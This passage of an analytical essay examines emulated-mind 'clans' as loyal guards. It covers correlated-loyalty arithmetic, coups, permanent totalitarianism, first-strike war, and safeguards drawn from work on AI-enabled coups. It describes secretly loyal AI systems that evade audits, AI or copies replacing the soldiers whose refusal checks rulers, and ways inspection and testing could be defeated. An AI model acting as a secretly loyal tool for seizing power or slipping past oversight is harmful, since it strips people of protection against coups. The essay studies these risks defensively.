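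A sponsor with a loyal clan could also ignore everybody else, and so might have no independent allies if the clan turned against it. This is a guess based on comparing two regions that differed in many other ways, including how families passed on power. The lesson also depends on whether the sponsor is an individual ruler or the system as a whole. The Mamluk Sultanate lasted from 1250 to 1517 (Blaydes 2018, *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*), so the system was durable even though many of its rulers weren't.

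### The arithmetic of common failure

A sponsor with one clan can't rely on differences among followers, as Ibn Saud could. If each of 100 separately chosen guards has an independent 1 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance of a disloyal majority is about 1 in 10⁷³. If all 100 are copies of one person with the same 1 percent chance, the chance of a disloyal majority is 1 percent. If the guards come from three separately chosen clans of about equal size, two of the clans must be disloyal to make a majority.

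| Guards | At least one disloyal | More than half disloyal | All disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separately chosen people | 63% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 100 copies of one person | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Copies from three clans | 3% | 0.03% | 1 in a million |

The relevant column depends on how many disloyal guards it would take to harm the sponsor. If any one guard could leak the location of a secret base, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one is disloyal. That chance is lowest for a single clan, at 1 percent, and highest for 100 different people. If the danger is a coup that the loyal guards would resist, the chance of a disloyal majority is more relevant, and it is highest for a single clan.

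The chance that all the clans are disloyal matters when one loyal clan is enough to stop the others. For example, a weapon might need three keys, one held by each clan. An unauthorised launch would require all three clans to be disloyal, which has a chance of 1 in a million. But any one clan could refuse a lawful order, so the chance that the weapon is unavailable when the sponsor needs it rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent. If any two keys were enough, that chance would fall to about 0.03 percent, but the chance of an unauthorised launch would rise to the same figure.

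These figures assume that the clans fail independently. That is reasonable for a private flaw, such as a gambling habit or a secret grudge, but much less so if the sponsor chose all three templates for their devotion to the same cause, such as land reform. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sponsor will one day do something that turns every supporter of land reform against it. The chance that all three clans are disloyal is then also about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the figure in the table. Adding a fourth clan of land reformers would hardly reduce it.

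### Remedies and their costs

The mamluks' failure at the succession suggests that guards should be loyal to an office. According to *Bureaucracy and Development*, the sociologist Max Weber wanted officials to owe "fealty to the purpose of the office" in exchange for secure tenure. Such guards would serve whoever lawfully held the post, even after the sponsor died or lost an election. Shulman suggested that copies of one saved state could enforce a liberal democratic constitution.

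Laws need interpreting, though, and a copy may be sure that a court has misread the constitution. So the sponsor needs a template who will accept a ruling that he or she thinks is mistaken. Ibn Saud's fighters respected an authority that ruled they must obey, but the rebels fought on. A judge who once enforced a law she had campaigned against would be a promising candidate, and the sponsor could stage similar rulings for her copies. However, such copies won't protect a sponsor who breaks the law, and anyone who gains control of the court will also control them.

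Using several templates protects against flaws peculiar to one of them, and would also protect against a shared grievance if the templates had different loyalties. One clan might come from a judge, another from a career soldier and another from a supporter of the government's programme. The sponsor could adapt Shulman's proposal for treaty inspections, in which each team includes copies from every party, to guard units. Every inspector would have an independent way to alert the outside world, and messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. A mixed guard unit with such alarms would find it hard to plot in secret. But the sponsor would have to test and monitor three sets of values, and Hanson's doubts about how easily anyone can detect differences in values would apply to each. The sponsor should also start with several clans rather than add them later, because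 when Turanshah brought in new men beside an established regiment, the regiment took it as a threat.

Narrow roles limit what a disloyal copy can do. If each copy guards one gate or checks one kind of document, a clan that wants to take over must coordinate across many posts, and the sponsor can restrict communication between them. Downs thought top officials needed duplicate channels of information, and ways to bypass the middle ranks, to find out how far others had departed from their orders. A sponsor could have copies from another clan report on whether the rural police are evicting people without a court order. Narrow roles don't suit a general or a chief minister, whose job is to coordinate everybody else, so these are the worst posts to give a zealot.

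A sponsor might test a planned compromise on a few copies before announcing it, as it would any important news. If the copies are outraged, the sponsor has to drop the compromise or replace its guards before the announcement. It can replace them only if it has other guards it trusts, so a sponsor with a single clan would in effect have given its guards a veto over its policies.

A less fervent template would be less likely to rebel over a compromise, but easier to bribe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a zealot's clan has a 0.1 percent chance of selling out and a 10 percent chance of rebelling if the sponsor departs from the cause. For a dutiful professional's clan, the figures are 2 percent and 1 percent. If *x* is the chance that the sponsor will depart from the cause, the total risk is roughly 0.1% + 10% × *x* for the zealot and 2% + 1% × *x* for the professional. The zealot is therefore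 the safer choice if *x* is below about 21 percent, and the professional is safer if it is above that.

With these figures, a zealot is the safer choice only if the sponsor is at least 79 percent sure it will stay true to the cause for as long as it uses the clan. A resistance movement that wants to drive out an invader and then disband might be that sure. A government that must win elections, balance budgets and negotiate with its neighbours for the next 30 years can't be, so it would do better with the professional.

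## How a loyal clan could endanger everyone else

If a government finds a template whose copies never rebel, never take bribes, and do what it wants for as long as it wants, it no longer has to worry about their loyalty. Everyone else's safety then depends on how good the government's intentions are.

Suppose a president orders his guards to keep the winner of an election out of office. He couldn't be sure how many human guards would obey, but a clan loyal to him would remove that doubt. The better he had chosen the clan's template, the less chance the winner would have of taking office.

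### Soldiers who might refuse

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Commanders sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission, and formed teams to arrest politicians. The decree lasted about six hours, according to The New Indian Express' *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026). The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison in September 2026.

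At least one officer was less willing. *법원, '선관위 출동 소극 대응' 군 간부 정직 2개월 징계 취소* (최, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Pressian, describes an officer in the Defense Counterintelligence Command who responded only passively to an order to go to the election commission. The military suspended him for two months for taking part in martial law, but a court has cancelled the suspension. His commander, Yeo In-hyung, received the longest of the five prison sentences.

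One officer's stalling didn't end martial law, and a single case can't show how common such reluctance is. But the commander and his subordinate responded very differently even though they served in the same unit. In a unit made up of copies of either one, everyone would have responded the same way.

Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officers to carry it out, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent. If they are instead copies of one officer with the same 10 percent chance of refusing, and they all decide alike, the chance is 90 percent. A president planning such an order can remove most of the remaining doubt by staging the situation for a few copies in advance and choosing another template if they refuse. A would-be dictator could use the same tests that help an honest sponsor find loyal guards to find people who will obey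 him.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this kind of reluctance has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI systems loyal only to a leader could replace all three, and strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. After a coup, the new ruler could also replace the people who had helped him.

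In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson gave an example from Ghana. Soldiers had taken power there but eventually handed it back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how they governed. The country couldn't function well without those people's cooperation, but a ruler with enough automated workers might not need it.

A plotter also doesn't need the whole army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes a military coup as an attempt to convince soldiers that everyone else has already accepted it. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have won, and soldiers who would have resisted stay in barracks because they don't want to be on the losing side. Davidson thinks a loyal tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest did nothing. A clan that fills only the palace guard could therefore be dangerous.

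Davidson and colleagues write about AI systems that surpass human experts, but their argument applies to any workers who can replace people in large numbers and who obey one leader. Emulations could do this, although emulated soldiers would need robot bodies. Selecting templates for loyalty to a leader would remove the check that soldiers' reluctance to shoot at a crowd places on that leader. Emulation alone need not remove it, because copies of an ordinary conscript would probably keep the conscript's reluctance.

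Emulations could also make a secret loyalty easier to arrange. Davidson and colleagues fear that the head of an AI company might secretly train systems to serve him, and they want auditors to search the training data and code for signs of this. A minister who wanted a secretly loyal clan could nominate an old friend with a spotless record. The emulation would be accurate, so an auditor would find no tampering.

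### A police state that could last

Shulman warned that a government could copy a few saved emulations billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with the same ideology, and reset the copies to keep that ideology from changing. There might be one such copy for each of the other residents, which would allow extremely detailed surveillance. Shulman thought this could lead to permanent totalitarianism.

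Cost may not prevent this surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about 88,000 dollars a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between 300 and 15,000 dollars a year. Emulations would probably cost more than this, because they have to reproduce a brain's workings in detail instead of just matching its abilities.

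Making such rule permanent is harder than reducing the resources it needs. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that could last for millions of years if it had uncontested military and economic dominance, could produce any number of reliably loyal workers, and tried to stay in power. A suitable clan would supply the workers and make a palace coup unlikely, because everyone in a position to stage one would be loyal.

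A loyal clan wouldn't by itself make a regime dominant over other countries. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Other countries can also weaken a regime by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Copies that restart from the same saved state every morning might never have time to lose faith, but a much stronger neighbour would still defeat them in a war.

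Rulers also die, and their successors may have different goals. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests a smaller effect, because the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Either way, a ruler who had himself emulated could avoid succession, and a clan loyal to him personally would never have to choose between his heirs.

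A regime that met all the conditions could leave its citizens with much of their freedom. Finnveden and colleagues think it would mainly have to stop anyone from building weapons that could threaten it or escaping into space to found a rival. It might not need to censor much, because citizens' opinions can't bring down a government that doesn't depend on its citizens. The same tools could protect a constitution that lets people change the government by voting, but they could not protect people from whoever decided to end voting.

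Finnveden and colleagues claim that permanent rule is feasible, not that it is likely, and they rely mainly on newly designed AI because emulations drift and keep some private desires. So a clan in one country could plausibly keep a dictator in power for decades, but permanent rule would require him to have no serious rivals abroad. He wouldn't need everything in place at the start, since a regime that expects to last 30 years can use that time to make itself more secure.

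### Losing 90 percent to win a war

A dictator who lacks dominance might try to win it. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely in a surprise attack, although retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Attacking would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but Shulman argues that for a superorganism it would be no worse than the routine deletion and replacement of its members, because the survivors could copy themselves back to their former number.

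Recovering from a 90 percent loss takes tenfold growth, or a little over three doublings. Shulman thinks an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. If each doubling took three weeks, the clan would recover in about ten weeks. But copies need computers to run on. Shulman expects the clan to use the spoils of war to supply them, yet an attack that completely destroys the enemy may leave little except land and raw materials.

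The copies would also need particular values for the loss not to matter. Each one must accept being ended, and what they care about must survive the war. Copies that want their clan to rule the world would lose nothing they value if the clan recovers, but copies devoted to land reform would lose most of the farmers who were supposed to get the land. The dead copies must also be replaceable. A gate guard is replaceable, but a general with 20 years of experience can be replaced only if a recent snapshot survives the bombing.

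A human sponsor has even more reason to object. If 50 million people also lived in the country of copies in Shulman's example, the same retaliation would kill about 45 million of them. The sponsor would probably die too, unless he had a deep bunker or an emulation of himself. An elected government could hardly agree to this, but a dictator with a bunker might, and copies loyal to him would launch the missiles. The attack would kill everyone in the other country and harm neighbours downwind, all without their consent.

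A clan with the wrong values might accept even worse odds. Suppose it cares only about how much of the world it eventually controls, and peace would leave it with half. An attack would win it everything unless retaliation also destroyed all its saved states, which has probability *q*. On average, it gains from attacking if 1 − *q* > 0.5, so it would accept any risk of its own extinction below 50 percent. This assumes the clan places no value on the other side's lives and sees nothing to gain from trade.

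Other countries would then have trouble deterring the clan. Deterrence works by threatening something the enemy values, which for such a clan means its saved states and hardware. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that the emulations in *The Age of Em* might live in a few giant cities, where a few big bombs could kill them all. But a clan that planned a war would hide copies elsewhere. A neighbour that concluded it couldn't deter the clan would have a reason to strike first, so the clan could make war more likely even if it never meant to start one.

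The 90 percent example partly supports Hanson's doubt about how much coordination depends on shared values. An attack needs the consent of only the few people who order and launch it, and everyone else may not hear about it until the retaliation arrives. Fearless copies are therefore most dangerous in those roles, even if there are only a few of them.

### Traits that outsiders should fear

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) concluded that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. It named whole brain emulation among the technologies that could let such people do lasting harm. The EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* mentions a proposal to make sure that candidates for emulation score low on measures of malevolence.

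Sponsors have their own reasons to reject some of these people. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* defines narcissism as an inflated sense of one's importance, an excessive need for admiration, a lack of empathy, and an obsession with fame or power. A narcissist would hate to make way for another copy. Psychopathy includes impulsiveness, which is bad in a guard, but a sponsor that planned to give brutal orders might want the boldness and callousness that also come with it.

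Fanatics are a bigger problem because they could pass a sponsor's tests honestly. They may be devoted to the cause, willing to neglect their own interests and unlikely to change their minds.

| Trait | Why a sponsor might want it | Why outsiders should fear it |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to die for the cause | Copies accept being replaced | Threats of retaliation don't deter them |
| Complete certainty | Their values don't drift | Nobody can persuade them or reach a compromise |
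| Hatred of the cause's enemies | They watch for intruders and refuse bribes | They may punish anyone who disagrees |
| Callousness | They carry out harsh orders | They carry out harsh orders |

Althaus has since written more about the second and third of these. He warns in *David Althaus's shortform* that fanatics may think it morally good to make "wrongdoers" suffer terribly, and that these may include everyone outside their ideology. He adds in a later comment that fanaticism can lock in disagreements about basic values and leave no room for trade or compromise. A reply to a reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with people who only want to conquer. A conqueror might accept a deal and has no reason to torture anyone after winning.

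*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also lists fanatics' disadvantages: they start from a weak position, reason badly about evidence, and struggle to build broad coalitions. But they have fervent followers, use extreme measures, and often do well in times of upheaval. Copying would largely remove the difficulty with coalitions, since a movement that can copy one capable believer doesn't need to recruit a million others. It wouldn't improve the believer's reasoning, so a clan of fanatics might still lose because all its members made the same mistake.

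Screening out malevolent candidates protects outsiders less than it seems to. Questionnaires that measure malevolence are easy to fake, and a selfless fanatic might score low even when answering honestly. Screening also depends on the sponsor wanting to protect outsiders, since a regime looking for callous guards could use the same test to select the people who score high.

### The hope of benevolent copies

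Shulman saw superorganisms as a possible safeguard as well as a threat, because they might prevent a disaster that nobody intends. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a clan with a small advantage can expand enormously, while one that falls behind can't afford to run. Suppose a software change makes workers more productive but sometimes drives them mad or alters their values. Clans that refused it would shrink, and after many such changes the surviving clans might care about nothing that people now value.

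Clans that could trust one another could agree to stop. Shulman's joint inspection teams would enforce the agreement. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and all their members would see the same camera feeds, so none could hide a violation from the others. If enough clans took part, the arrangement would grow into a single world authority. Shulman acknowledged that this would raise the risk of an authority with bad values, and suggested carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations to make them benevolent.

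Somebody has to decide what counts as benevolent. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a reader objects that confident, seemingly rational people who think of themselves as benevolent can support mass violence, as well as fanatics. The reader's example is the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. A sponsor that looks for benevolence will probably look for people who share its view of what is good, and it may be the last to notice when that view is wrong.

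Salamon made a different case for emulation, that it is a safer route to advanced AI. People understand human minds better than designed ones, so they could prepare more of the safeguards in advance. Emulations could also give people more time to make AI safe. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. If an AI project had a similar lead and could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they could do 4,000 years of thinking in those four years.

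The 4,000 years would help only if the researchers used them for safety, and a clan loyal to an ambitious ruler could spend them on weapons. Salamon recognised that a single clan might take over, and that a "Big Brother" could use resets to keep people's goals from changing. She was least certain whether anyone could make emulation arrive first, because the research that leads to it also speeds up brain-like AI. Finnveden and colleagues expected designed AI to come earlier, which now looks right, since no one has emulated even a fly. Emulations may therefore arrive too late to make the first advanced AI safe, but a ruler could still use them.

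Hanson doubts that large groups can keep shared values. If he is right, a world authority made of like-minded copies would eventually break up, whether it was benevolent or tyrannical. His argument is less reassuring about coups, because a palace guard is a small team and would only have to stay united for days.

### Safeguards, and what is wrong with them

Rival parties could choose a template together. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values might jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. With emulations, the groups would have to find a suitable person instead of designing one. If a government and its opposition each accepted one in ten of 5,000 suitable candidates, and their verdicts were independent, about 50 people would satisfy both. In a bitter dispute, though, anyone the government trusts is likely to alarm the opposition, and there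 might be no one both would accept. A template who pleases both sides could also be indifferent to people who had no say in the choice, such as foreigners or a small minority.

If the parties can't agree on one person, each could choose its own clan and insist that both clans serve in every unit. Davidson described a version of this to Filan, in which one company's AI controls a military robot and a rival company's AI can shut it down. A plotter would then need the help of both. The clans might still make a deal that harms everyone else. An inspector's alarm is useful only if somebody outside has the power to respond.

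Guards in mixed units also need instructions to resist a coup. Telling them to stay out of any constitutional crisis is risky, since a coup by a tenth of the army succeeds because the others stay out. Copies of one lawful template may be unusually good at resisting, since each would know that the others would refuse to go along too. A false radio announcement that the whole army had changed sides would be less likely to fool them.

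Loyalty to law would protect the election winner, but that protection depends on what the law is and who interprets it. A head of state can take over gradually by filling the courts and legislature with supporters and changing the rules, which Davidson says happened in Venezuela. Copies that obeyed every valid law might go along with each step.

Davidson and colleagues consider three ways for guards to settle unclear cases, and find a danger in each. If the guards follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, the writers gain too much power. If they defer completely to a court or committee, its members could stage the coup themselves. If they interpret the text themselves, somebody may find an unforeseen loophole. Human soldiers have the same problem, but they would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the right to govern. A sponsor could stage such a ruling to find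 a template who would also ignore it.

Requiring copies to obey the law can also be too rigid. Filan pointed out to Davidson that the United States began by breaking illegally from Britain, and Davidson agreed that an automated army would have built-in answers to questions such as what to do if California declared independence. The objection is stronger under a dictatorship, because copies that always obeyed the law would enforce the dictator's laws.

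Open testing would let courts, opposition parties and independent experts each check a clan by staging their own situations for copies from the saved state. Davidson and colleagues propose storing a digital fingerprint of an AI model in several safe places, so that people can later confirm that nobody has changed the model. The same method would show whether the palace guards started from the saved state the testers examined. It wouldn't work for a general who had been running for ten years, because ordinary learning would also change the fingerprint.

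Testing can't be fully open, however. Anyone with a copy of the saved state could practise bribing or deceiving it in private until something worked, then use the same trick on every guard. More testers would also mean more harm to the tested copies. Giving several rival bodies limited, supervised access seems better than either secrecy or publication.

A simpler safeguard is to keep people in the posts where refusal matters most. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only the human army should deal with a rebellion at home. They also suggest that no one person should command too many of these weapons, and that large operations should need several people's approval. Under similar rules for emulations, copies could inspect cargo or guard a distant border while people guarded the parliament. This would cost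 more, and it would fail if the human army became too weak to resist the copies, but it wouldn't require finding a perfect template or reading a copy's mind.

The best time to agree on any of these rules is before the first scan. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders should want protection against coups while they don't know who will be able to stage one. A president who already has a loyal clan knows that he could stage one himself, and no one may be able to make him accept inspectors.
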